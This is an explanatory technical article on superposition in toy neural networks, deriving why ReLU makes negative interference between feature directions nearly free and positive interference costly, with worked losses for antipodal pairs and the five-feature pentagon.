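# Why ReLU makes negative interference between features nearly free and positive interference costly

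## How one feature disturbs another, and what ReLU removes

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from the previous list. Researchers often describe what a trained network represents about its input in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, with a strength that is zero when the property is absent and positive when it is present. On the usual account, every feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and the layer is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by that feature's strength.

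A layer of m numbers has at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than m features, which researchers call superposition, but then some of the features' directions overlap, and an active feature shifts the number the network computes for another. This shift is called interference, or crosstalk. Positive interference raises the number, and negative interference lowers it.

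Many networks pass such numbers through ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU therefore affects negative and positive interference differently. When a feature is absent, its correct value is zero. ReLU changes a negative number to zero but lets a positive number through, so the output shows a feature that is not there. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* and built a small network, usually called the toy model, that later papers still use to study it.

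### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues made up features to study. The input x is a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature. A feature is active with probability p, called its density. When it is active, its strength is uniformly random between 0 and 1; otherwise it is zero. In the basic version, all features have the same density and are independent.

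The network squeezes these n strengths through a hidden layer h of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column i, written W_i, is the direction of feature i. The decoder reuses these columns, which makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h and W_j (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results), adds a learned constant b_j (the bias), and applies ReLU. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU at the end because a real network that uses a feature in a computation will apply an activation function to it. They also trained a linear version without the ReLU for comparison.

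Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, averaged over inputs:

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The importance I_i weights the squared error on feature i. This error is the same whether the output is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, so any difference between positive and negative interference must come from the ReLU.

### The readout

The readout of feature j is the number that the network computes for it just before applying ReLU. Multiplying out WᵀWx + b gives

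r_j = ‖W_j‖² x_j + Σ (W_i·W_j) x_i + b_j

where the sum runs over all features i other than j. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the reconstruction in this form. The first term is the feature's own signal. Training brings the length of a stored feature's direction close to 1, so this term is close to the true strength x_j. The sum is the interference.

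Each term of the sum is an overlap, W_i·W_j, times the strength of the other feature. The overlap is zero when the two directions are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is smaller and negative when it is larger. If both directions have length 1, the overlap is the cosine of that angle. Because the decoder reuses the feature directions, feature i disturbs feature j by the same factor as j disturbs i. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a decoder with separately learned directions need not have this symmetry, because the disturbance then depends on the overlap between one feature's readout direction and the other's feature direction.

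### An overlap of one half, with either sign

Suppose features i and j have directions of length 1, the biases are zero, and feature i is active at strength 1. The overlap between the directions is +0.5 if they are 60° apart and −0.5 if they are 120° apart. The table gives the squared error on feature j for three strengths of j.

| Strength of j | Overlap | Readout of j | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
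|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The linear decoder is off by 0.5 in every row, so its squared error is always 0.25. ReLU changes two of the six rows. When j is absent and the overlap is negative, the error drops to zero. When j is active at 0.4, interference of −0.5 takes the readout below zero and ReLU returns 0. The feature is lost from the output, but the output can't go below zero, so the squared error is limited to 0.4² = 0.16. When j is active at full strength, both readouts are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the error is the same for either sign of the overlap.

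A positive push of size a on feature j causes a squared error of a², whatever the feature's strength x_j. A negative push of the same size causes a squared error of a² or x_j², whichever is smaller. So in this setting negative interference never causes more error than positive interference of the same size, and it causes just as much when feature j is at least as strong as the push.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls the two situations alternating and simultaneous interference. Interference is alternating when only one of the two features is present and the network has to tell which, and simultaneous when both are present. Most of the interference that ReLU removes in the table is alternating, so the total harm from a negative overlap depends on how often the two features are active together.

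Shi and colleagues give an example of how much interference ReLU can remove. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120° apart, so every overlap is −0.5. If one feature is active at strength t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU returns t, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without error, at any strength, as long as only one is active at a time. If all three are active at the same strength, their directions add up to zero. The hidden layer is then the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

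### The interference term in the loss

The same asymmetry is visible in the training loss. Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by the number of active features. When none is active, the output is just ReLU(b), so the only possible error comes from positive biases. When exactly one feature is active, the loss has two parts. One measures how well the network returns the active feature. The other is the interference term:

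Σ ∫ I_j · ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

The sum is over all pairs of an active feature i and an absent feature j, and the integral is over the active feature's strength x_i from 0 to 1. Each term squares the ReLU's output for the absent feature.

In the linear model, the corresponding term is Σ I_j (W_j·W_i)², and squaring removes the sign of the overlap. Any two features that are not at right angles therefore add to the loss, and storing more features than the model has dimensions is never worthwhile. In the ReLU model, the ReLU is applied before the squaring, so the sign matters. If the overlap is negative and the bias is zero or below, the input to the ReLU is negative for every positive feature strength, and the pair adds nothing to the loss. With zero bias and an importance of 1, a positive overlap a adds a²/3, or about 0.083 when a is 0.5.

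Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, also solved the integral for other biases. For a bias b between −a and 0, a positive overlap a contributes (a + b)³/(3a). With an overlap of 0.5, a bias of −0.1 roughly halves the contribution, to 0.043, and a bias of −0.5 removes it. A negative bias can therefore let ReLU remove positive interference as it does negative interference. But the same bias also lowers the readout of feature j on inputs where j is present.

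The importance of the one-active case depends on the data. According to Roe and Goldstein's *Alternative Models of Superposition*, with five features at a density of 0.05, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and about 2% contain more. The formula therefore covers about nine in ten of the non-empty inputs. With a hundred independent features at the same density, five are active on average and only about 3% of inputs have exactly one. The formula can still be useful for larger models, because the trained networks of Elhage and colleagues often arrange features so that each one overlaps with only a few others, and two active features that do not overlap do not disturb each other.

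The trained networks also behave as the formula suggests they should. With 20 features of unequal importance and 5 hidden dimensions, the linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored extra ones, at first in antipodal pairs, where two features point in exactly opposite directions and so have negative overlap. Positive interference and negative biases appeared only at the highest sparsity, when the network stored all the features.

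Larger versions of the toy model give similar but less clear evidence. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examined fully trained networks with a density of only 0.001. The directions formed no tidy shape, but the overlaps between different features had an upper limit. We would expect a limit on positive overlaps if they do more harm than negative ones. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and used the word "harmful" only for positive overlaps.

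The asymmetry need not change how fast the loss falls as the hidden layer gets wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this rate in the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. When the network stored nearly all of its features, the loss was inversely proportional to the width over a wide range of data, and neither ReLU nor the biases affected that rate. If overlaps scatter evenly around zero, ReLU removes about half of the interference term at every width, which makes the loss smaller without making it fall faster.

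### What the asymmetry depends on

Negative interference adds little to the loss because of four properties of this set-up, and changing any one of them changes the result. An absent feature has a target of exactly zero, feature strengths are never negative, the activation function outputs zero for all negative inputs, and the loss penalizes false activity.

Suppose the correct output for an absent feature were 0.2 instead of zero, and the readout started at 0.2. A push of −0.5 would take the readout to −0.3, and ReLU would return 0. The squared error would then be 0.04 instead of zero, still far below the 0.25 from a push of +0.5.

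Unlike ReLU, the linear decoder has no flat part, so its value in the table is 0.25 in every row. Some activation functions lie between the two and return small negative numbers for some negative inputs, so a readout below zero leaves a small error.

ReLU's advantage is specific to losses that penalise false activity, as the toy model's squared error does. Roe and Goldstein trained a network with 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU, and counted the error on only one target feature per example. Under that loss, false activity of either sign on an absent feature adds no error, so a ReLU could not help by removing it. The network gave all 100 features a direction in the plane. When Roe and Goldstein fed in the features one at a time, the correct output was the largest for 31 of them. They concluded that superposition does not always need a nonlinear activation function. Commenters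 on the post objected that ignoring the absent features makes the task unrealistically easy, since a network has to read features back with little error as well as store them. Both views can be compatible with the asymmetry between negative and positive interference.

The asymmetry also depends on feature strengths being nonnegative. If feature i can take the value −1, an overlap of −0.5 shifts the readout of j by −0.5 × −1 = +0.5, which ReLU lets through. For the same value of i, an overlap of +0.5 shifts the readout by −0.5, which ReLU removes. If i is equally often +1 and −1 while j is absent, the average squared error is 0.125 for either overlap, so the asymmetry disappears.

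It is debatable whether real features are one-sided. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on tools for finding features inside trained networks, argues that many properties naturally run in two directions, such as from male to female or from negative to positive sentiment. One can always split such a property into two features, one for each end, so that neither has a negative strength. The split restores the asymmetry between positive and negative interference, but the network then has to store two features instead of one signed feature, and *AbsTopK* treats the split as a distortion of the underlying concept.

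## Two features on one dimension

The smallest network in which the asymmetry can matter has two features and a hidden layer of one number. Each feature's direction is a single weight, w₁ or w₂, and the hidden layer is h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Two directions on a line can't be perpendicular, so the features always overlap if both weights are non-zero. The overlap is positive if the weights have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Avoiding interference requires setting one weight to zero, which drops that feature.

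This case is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose both features have an importance of 1 and the same density p, and their strengths are uniformly distributed, as in the basic toy model. Both are active on the same input with probability q, the joint rate, and when they are, their strengths are independent. The joint rate q is p² if the features are independent, 0 if they are mutually exclusive, and p if they always occur together. The loss of an arrangement is its expected squared error, summed over both features.

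A uniform strength has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. Each feature is active with probability p and zero otherwise, so x₁ and x₂ each have a mean of p/2 and a mean square of p/3. The product x₁x₂ is non-zero only when both features are active, so its average is q/4.

### Three arrangements and their costs

In the first case, the two features have opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1 and zero bias. The hidden layer is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.8, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs. Errors occur only when both features are active. At strengths 0.8 and 0.3, for example, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both outputs are 0.3 too low.

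Both errors always equal the strength of the weaker feature, m, so the squared error is 2m². For two independent uniform strengths, the weaker one exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², and the average of m² is

∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

with t running from 0 to 1. An input with both features active therefore costs 1/3 on average. Such inputs have probability q, which gives

cost of opposite directions = q/3

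Now let both features use the same direction. With two weights of 1, both outputs would be x₁ + x₂, and a feature active on its own would appear at full strength in both outputs. Shorter weights reduce this error. If both weights are 1/√2, so that their squared length is 1/2, each output is the average of the two strengths, (x₁ + x₂)/2. Each output is then wrong by half the difference between the strengths, and the squared errors add up to (x₁ − x₂)²/2. Averaging this gives (p/3 + p/3 − 2 · q/4)/2, or

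cost of the same direction = p/3 − q/4

With two equal weights and zero bias, the best squared length for each weight is 1/2 at every p and q. ReLU has no effect here because neither readout is ever negative.

The remaining option is to drop a feature. With weights 1 and 0, the network returns feature 1 exactly. Its output for feature 2 is a constant, set by the bias. The best constant is the feature's mean, p/2, and the expected squared error is then the feature's variance:

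cost of dropping one feature = p/3 − p²/4

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) derives this loss for strengths of any mean and variance. Trained networks use the bias this way. In the 20-feature experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a network that stored only five features had a bias of zero for those five and a positive bias, equal to the mean, for the rest.

### When opposite directions cost least

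Opposite directions cost less than the same direction if q/3 < p/3 − q/4. Moving the q terms to one side gives 7q/12 < p/3, or

q/p < 4/7

The ratio q/p is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. Opposite directions are therefore the better of the two options unless the second feature is active more than 57% of the time when the first is.

Putting the two features in opposite directions gives a lower loss than dropping one if q/p < 1 − 3p/4, which is almost always true for rare features. Putting them in the same direction gives a lower loss than dropping one only if q > p², which means that the features occur together more often than by chance. The table gives the three losses for a density of 0.1.

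| Features | Joint rate q | Opposite directions | Same direction | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0.0333 | 0.0308 |
| Always together | 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.0083 | 0.0308 |

For independent features, using opposite directions gives about a ninth of the loss from using the same direction or dropping a feature. The advantage grows as the features become rarer, because the loss for opposite directions, q/3, equals p²/3 when the features are independent, while the other two losses shrink only in proportion to p. At a density of 0.01, each of those losses is about 99 times as large. Using the same direction gives exactly the same loss as dropping a feature at every density, so two independent features gain nothing from sharing it.

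Two features that never occur together can share one dimension without error if they have opposite directions. For features that always occur together, giving both the same direction is best, but the error is still 0.0083 because their strengths differ. If their strengths were always equal, the same direction would reconstruct both features exactly. With opposite directions, h would then be zero on every input and carry no information about either feature.

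The figure of 4/7 depends on the uniform strengths, which Elhage and colleagues call an arbitrary choice. For strengths v from some other distribution, the same steps give a limit on q/p of

E[v²] / (2E[m²] + E[v]²)

where E stands for the average and m is again the weaker of two independent strengths. If an active feature always has strength 1, every average is 1 and the limit is 1/3. Opposite directions do worse here because two active features of equal strength cancel completely. For exponentially distributed strengths, which Elhage and colleagues consider just as natural as uniform ones, the limit is 1. Two exponential strengths are often very unequal, so the weaker one, which sets the error, tends to be small. Opposite directions then cost less than the same direction for every pair that does not always occur together.

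Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, and Shi and colleagues both consider features that always have strength 1 when active. For independent features with density p, they find that giving two features opposite directions produces a loss of 2p², while dropping one produces a loss of p, so opposite directions are better when p is below 1/2. This assumes that the output for the dropped feature is zero. Shi and colleagues point out that outputting its mean would be better. That reduces the loss from dropping it to p − p² and lowers the limit to 1/3, which agrees with the formula above.

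All these losses are for fixed candidates and are not minimized over all weights and biases, so a trained network may reach a lower loss with unequal weights, other lengths or other biases.

### The same pair without ReLU

Without ReLU, the outputs of the opposite pair are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, each wrong by the full strength of the other feature. The loss is 2p/3 however often the two features occur together, or 0.0667 at a density of 0.1. That is slightly worse than the loss of 0.0617 from storing neither feature and always outputting their means.

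This comparison is unfair to the linear decoder because it keeps weights that suit a ReLU. When trained with its own weights and a free bias, a linear network of this kind learns to project the data onto its principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most. Prieto and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both use this older result as a point of comparison. For two features of equal variance, the first component depends on the sign of their covariance, (q − p²)/4. The inputs vary most along the direction in which both features increase together if the covariance is positive, and along the direction in which one increases as the other decreases if it is negative.

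The best opposite weights for a linear decoder are 1/√2 and −1/√2, with a bias of p/2 on each output. Feature 1's output is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + p/2, so its error is (x₁ + x₂ − p)/2, and the error for feature 2 is the same. The two squared errors add up to (x₁ + x₂ − p)²/2, which averages to half the variance of x₁ + x₂:

cost of opposite directions, linear decoder = p/3 − p²/2 + q/4

For a mutually exclusive pair, a linear decoder with a bias has a loss of p/3 − p²/2 when the features point in opposite directions, or 0.0283 at a density of 0.1. The loss is 0.0333 when they share a direction and 0.0308 when one feature is dropped, so a linear decoder also does best with opposite directions, though only slightly. This is because exclusive features have a weak negative correlation. When one is active, the other is zero, which is below its mean, and the decoder can use that information if it has a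 bias. Without the bias, both placements have a loss of p/3.

Opposite placement alone therefore does not prove that the decoder uses ReLU. For an exclusive pair, ReLU reduces the loss from 0.0283 to zero. The next table compares the two decoders at a density of 0.1. Placing both features in the same direction gives the same loss with either decoder, so that case has only one column.

| Joint rate q | Opposite, with ReLU | Opposite, linear | Same direction, either decoder |
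|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mutually exclusive) | 0 | 0.0283 | 0.0333 |
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.0033 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| 0.03 (three times chance) | 0.0100 | 0.0358 | 0.0258 |
| 0.1 (always together) | 0.0333 | 0.0533 | 0.0083 |

The pair with q = 0.03 shows the difference between the linear and ReLU decoders most clearly. These features occur together three times as often as they would by chance, so a linear decoder does better when they share a direction. With ReLU, opposite directions give less than half the loss of a shared direction. Opposite placement is therefore much stronger evidence of ReLU's effect when q is between p² and 4p/7 than it is for an exclusive pair. The lengths of the directions also distinguish the decoders, since the squared weights add up to 1 in the best linear solution and to 2 in the opposite pair with ReLU.

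For independent features, the linear decoder's loss is the same for every direction. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a notebook, trains linear and ReLU networks on this two-feature problem. When both features were equally important, the linear networks settled on different directions in different runs, both for dense data and for data with a density of 0.2, probably because every direction gives the same loss. The notebook attributes some of the variation on sparse data to local minima, but the only local minima here form a ring of equally good solutions.

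When one feature was ten times as important as the other, the notebook's linear networks kept the important feature and used the bias to output the mean of the other. They did this at both densities, so sparse data alone did not lead a linear network to store both features.

With ReLU added, the network learned weights of opposite sign at a density of 0.2, where at least one of the two features is absent on 96% of inputs. When both features were always active, it returned to a solution like the linear one. Both results fit the losses above. At a density of 0.2, the loss is 0.0133 for opposite directions and 0.0567 for dropping a feature. At a density of 1, it is 0.333 for opposite directions and 0.083 for either alternative. The notebook lists weights of about 1 and −1, or 0.7 and −0.7, as typical results for sparse data with ReLU. The second pair has the same length, as a vector, as the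 linear solution, so those networks may not have made full use of the ReLU.

Shi and colleagues compare the decoders by the share of each feature's variance that they recover. The best linear decoder recovers half of it from an opposite pair of independent features, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. At a density of 0.1, it is 89% if active features always have strength 1 and 95% if their strengths are uniformly distributed. Some researchers test for a feature by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to a network's hidden layer. A poor score doesn't necessarily mean the feature is absent, because a decoder with a ReLU might read it well.

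A network with a ReLU does not always use it to filter out interference. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on correlated features and found that the ones with very narrow hidden layers arranged the features as a linear network does. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions appeared only when the hidden layer was wider.

### The trained networks of 2022

Elhage and colleagues trained the two-feature network to find out which arrangement it would learn. The features were independent. The first had an importance of 1, and the second, called the extra feature, had an importance that ranged from 0.1 to 10. The density of both features ranged from 1 to 0.01. For each combination of importance and density, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then recorded whether the extra feature was missing, shared the dimension with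 the first feature, or had the dimension to itself.

"Toy Models of Superposition" compared its trained models with a calculation for three fixed weight settings: 1 and 0, which drops the extra feature; 0 and 1, which drops the first feature; and 1 and −1, which stores both in opposite directions. A map of the best setting at each density and importance is called a phase diagram. In both the calculated and the trained version, the features shared the dimension only if they were sparse enough, and how sparse they had to be depended on their relative importance.

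The costs derived above give the approximate position of the boundary. In the opposite pair each feature has an expected squared error of q/6. If the extra feature has importance I, the pair costs (1 + I)q/6. For I up to 1, the alternative is to drop the extra feature, at a cost of I(p/3 − p²/4). With q = p², opposite directions cost less if

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

Sharing the dimension is better than dropping a feature only if the features' density is below a limit, which is the 4/7 found above when they are equally important. The limit falls to 0.44 when the extra feature has an importance of 0.5, and to 0.16 at an importance of 0.1. If the extra feature is the more important of the two, the alternative to sharing is to drop the first one, and the limit is again 0.44 at an importance of 2 and 0.16 at an importance of 10. A large difference in importance makes sharing less attractive because sharing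 harms the important feature as much as the minor one. The three regimes meet at equal importance and a density of 4/7.

The change from one regime to another was sharp, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a phase change, meaning a discontinuous change. In their calculation, the loss curves of two weight settings cross at the boundary. The lowest loss is continuous there, but its slope changes suddenly and the best weights jump from one setting to the other. The calculation is weak evidence for a phase change, because a jump is unavoidable with only three settings to choose from. The trained networks are better evidence, since their weights could take any value in between. Tom McGrath of DeepMind and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research each replicated the phase-change experiments.

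Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features and two dimensions, where a network can represent two features in opposite directions on one dimension. It can pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. The diagrams again showed sharp boundaries between regimes. The calculation did not include arrangements in which all three features overlap.

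### The exact loss without biases

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, McGrath solved the two-feature case without bias terms. He treated inputs on which a feature is zero separately. For the other inputs, he replaced the ReLU by restricting the integral to the region where the readout is positive. The integral then has an exact solution, which gives the loss for every pair of weights.

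Many of the minima McGrath found resembled one of the three fixed settings. Another, with both weights close to 1/√2, appeared when the features were dense and both were important. He called this the "confused feature" regime because the network outputs a mixture of the two features in place of each one. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution for uncorrelated features.

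The additional minimum is the same-direction arrangement derived above, which was not among the three settings in the 2022 calculation. Its loss is lower than that of dropping a feature because the model has no biases. Without a bias, the output for a dropped feature is zero instead of p/2, so dropping it gives a loss of p/3. The same-direction arrangement needs no bias, so its loss is still p/3 − p²/4. With biases, the two losses are equal for independent features of equal importance.

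Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, a conference talk, gave the full solution for independent features of equal importance. Among weights with the same sign, the minimum is at exactly 1/√2 for every density. Among weights with opposite signs, the two weights have equal size at the minimum, and the square of each is

w² = (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p)

This is slightly more than 1. Weights of larger magnitude compensate a little for inputs on which both features are active, where the output for the stronger feature is too low. At a density of 0.1, the weights are about 1.007 and −1.007, and the loss is 0.00332, compared with 0.00333 for the fixed candidate. The fixed candidate is very close to the true minimum for sparse features. It is less accurate for dense features, and at a density of 1, w² would be 1.5.

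In Gerraty's solution, the opposite-sign minimum has the lowest loss up to a density of 0.582, above which the same-sign minimum does. For the fixed candidates, the switch comes at 4/7, or about 0.571. Repeating the calculation with a general joint rate q extends the result to correlated pairs. If both weights have the same size, opposite directions give the lower loss whenever q/p is below 0.582.

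Both minima exist at every density strictly between 0 and 1, so a network can end up in the worse one. To switch from weights with the same sign to weights with opposite signs, a network has to move one weight through zero, where the loss is at least p/3. At a density of 0.1, the loss at the same-sign minimum is 0.0308, and it would have to rise to 0.0333 before it could fall to 0.0033 at the other minimum. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss in small steps, so a network without biases that starts with two small weights of the same sign will stay at about nine times the loss at the better minimum. This is a good reason to train several networks at each point, as Elhage and colleagues did, although their networks had biases and so a different loss surface.

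McGrath also found combinations of density and importance with two minima, and noted that the range of starting weights that leads to the better one can be much smaller than the range that leads to the other. He suggested that networks moving from one minimum to another might explain the sudden drops in loss that Elhage and colleagues saw when training larger toy models.

His solution also shows that the boundaries in the phase diagram are not sharp everywhere. The change between opposite directions and the same direction appeared to be discontinuous, and Gerraty's calculation confirms this when the features are equally important. Elsewhere, the best weights changed smoothly with density, passing through values not included in any of the fixed settings. According to McGrath, this is why the trained phase diagram looks blurred around the point where its three regimes meet.

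## Five features in a plane: when positive interference cannot be avoided

A line has room for two features in opposite directions. A third would have to point the same way as one of them, so their overlap would be positive. In m dimensions, a network can store at most 2m features without any positive overlap. The limit for a plane is four, so a fifth feature always causes positive interference.

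### How many directions fit

The proof removes one dimension at a time. Take some non-zero vectors in m dimensions, no two of which have a positive dot product. Pick one, scale it to length 1 and call it u. From every other vector v, subtract the part that lies along u:

v' = v − (v·u)u

The remainders lie in the m − 1 dimensions at right angles to u. For any two of them,

v'·w' = v·w − (v·u)(w·u)

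Neither v·u nor w·u is positive, so their product is zero or more, and subtracting it from v·w cannot give a positive result. The remainders therefore meet the same condition as the original vectors, in one fewer dimension.

A remainder is zero only if its vector lies on the same line as u. Since that vector's overlap with u is not positive, it must point the opposite way. Only one vector can do this, because two of them would overlap positively with each other. So each round uses up one dimension and removes at most two vectors, u and its opposite. After m − 1 rounds, one dimension is left, and it holds at most two vectors, so there are at most 2m vectors in total.

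The limit is lower if every overlap must be strictly negative. With three or more vectors, u then cannot have an opposite, because any third vector that overlaps negatively with one of the two would overlap positively with the other. Each round therefore removes only u, and the total is at most m + 1. *Vectors with Mutually Obtuse Angles*, a classroom note from Montana State University, uses this argument to show that at most three such vectors fit in a plane and four in three-dimensional space. Both limits go back to Rankin's *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions* (1955). In *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (2019), Naszódi and Polyanskii prove them using the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps instead.

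Placing one antipodal pair on each of m perpendicular axes gives 2m vectors. The overlap is −1 between two directions on the same axis and zero between directions on different axes. *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix* (Fuglede, 2014) shows that this is the only arrangement that reaches 2m, apart from rotations and changes of length. If some vector had no opposite, picking it as u would remove one vector in that round instead of two, leaving room for at most 2m − 1 in total. So all 2m vectors have opposites, and each pair must be at right angles to every other vector.

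### Why the directions are exactly opposite

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes negative interference of any size, so overlaps of −1, −0.5 and zero are equally good. Two features that share a plane with no others could be 90°, 120° or 180° apart without any error on such inputs. Yet in trained networks they often end up very close to 180° apart. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports two antipodal pairs in a toy model with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999, within about one degree of 180°.

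Two opposite features leave more room for other features than two features 120° apart. The opposite pair takes up only one dimension of the plane, leaving the other free for a second pair, while the 120° pair takes up both.

Fuglede's results quantify this advantage. Any set of directions without positive overlaps splits into groups at right angles to one another, and a group that spans r dimensions holds at most r + 1 features. Each group gains at most one extra feature, so a network fits the most features by forming as many groups as possible. Antipodal pairs allow the most groups because each pair spans only one dimension. With 30 dimensions, a single group could hold 31 features, ten tetrahedra 40, fifteen triangles 45, and thirty pairs 60.

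Once the space is full, avoiding positive overlap also fixes the angles between features. Suppose that two opposite pairs fill a plane and one direction turns by 10°. It is then 80° from one of its neighbours, which gives an overlap of +0.17. Turning it the other way creates the same overlap with its other neighbour. When there are fewer than 2m features, some directions can move without causing positive overlap, so not every angle is fixed.

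Inputs with two active features matter less here than one might expect. Suppose a plane holds only three features, all rare, with directions of length 1 and zero biases, and each pair is active together with probability q. The loss is about 3q/8 for a triangle and slightly lower, q/3, for an opposite pair with the third feature at right angles. An overlap of −1 adds more loss than an overlap of −0.5, but the triangle has three overlaps and the other arrangement has only one.

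### The pentagon

Five directions in a plane form five angles between neighbours, which add up to 360°, so at least one of them is 72° or less. In a regular pentagon, all five are exactly 72°. If all the pentagon's directions have length 1, each feature has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 with each of the other two features.

Let one feature be active at strength 1, with zero biases. Without ReLU, the squared errors on the four absent features are

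2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 0.191 + 1.309 = 1.5

With ReLU, the two negative readouts become zero, and an error of 0.191 remains. ReLU removes 87% of the total.

Shi and colleagues give the lowest possible sum of squared overlaps for directions of length 1. For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5, counting every feature's overlap with every other. The pentagon reaches it, with 1.5 for each feature. A linear decoder that reuses the feature directions can't lower this total by moving them. A ReLU decoder benefits from the pentagon because most of the total comes from negative overlaps.

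The remaining 0.191 comes from the two near neighbours, whose readouts are each 0.309. A bias of −0.309 on every feature brings both down to zero, but it also lowers the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.691. The network can restore it to 1 by scaling up its weights and biases. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies the output by α, because ReLU(αx) = α ReLU(x) for positive α. Here α must be 1/0.691, or 1.447, so the squared length of each direction rises from 1 to 1.447 and the bias becomes −0.309 × 1.447 = −0.447.

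One can check the result by writing the two conditions directly. With squared length s and bias b, the active feature should have a readout of 1 and its near neighbours a readout of 0:

s + b = 1

0.309s + b = 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.691s = 1, so again s = 1.447 and b = −0.447.

This solution is exact only for features at full strength. The bias always subtracts the same amount, but the interference it is meant to remove shrinks as the feature weakens. A feature active at 0.5 has a readout of 1.447 × 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.276, little more than half the correct value. Below a strength of 0.309, the feature's output is zero.

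The lowest loss lies between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues found that, for the pentagon, a length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282 minimize the loss on inputs with exactly one active feature, whose strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The table compares the three settings, and its last column gives the squared error summed over all five outputs and averaged over the active feature's strength.

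| Squared length | Bias | Output at strength 1 | Each near neighbour | Output at strength 0.5 | Each near neighbour | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1.370 | −0.282 | 1.088 | 0.141 | 0.403 | 0 | 0.016 |

The setting with the lowest loss lets some false activity through when a feature is strong, but it damages weak features less. Its error is about a quarter of that with length 1 and zero bias.

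Storing a fifth feature in a pentagon is worthwhile only with a well-chosen length and bias. Two antipodal pairs represent four features without error when one of the four is active. If the fifth feature is left out and its output is always zero, the average squared error when it is active is 1/3. It is active in one input in five, so the average error over all inputs is 0.067. A pentagon with length 1 and zero bias has almost the same error, 0.064. The best length and bias reduce this to 0.016.

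Chen and colleagues also examined six features in a plane. The best hexagon needs a squared length of 1.744 and a bias of −0.618, because its near neighbours are only 60° apart. Its loss was 0.048, compared with 0.069 for a pentagon with the sixth feature missing. When they sampled weights according to how well the weights fitted the data, hexagons became more common than pentagons once there were 600 to 700 training examples.

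In ordinary training, by contrast, some runs went from two pairs to a pentagon, but none went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues also remark that networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. On sparse enough data, this may be because training fails to find the hexagon, which has the lower loss when only one feature is active. The hexagon could lose that advantage when features are often active together.

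### Two pairs at one density, a pentagon at another

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model with two hidden dimensions on five features of unequal importance. On dense data, the model stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important as two antipodal pairs. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in a pentagon, with positive interference between neighbours.

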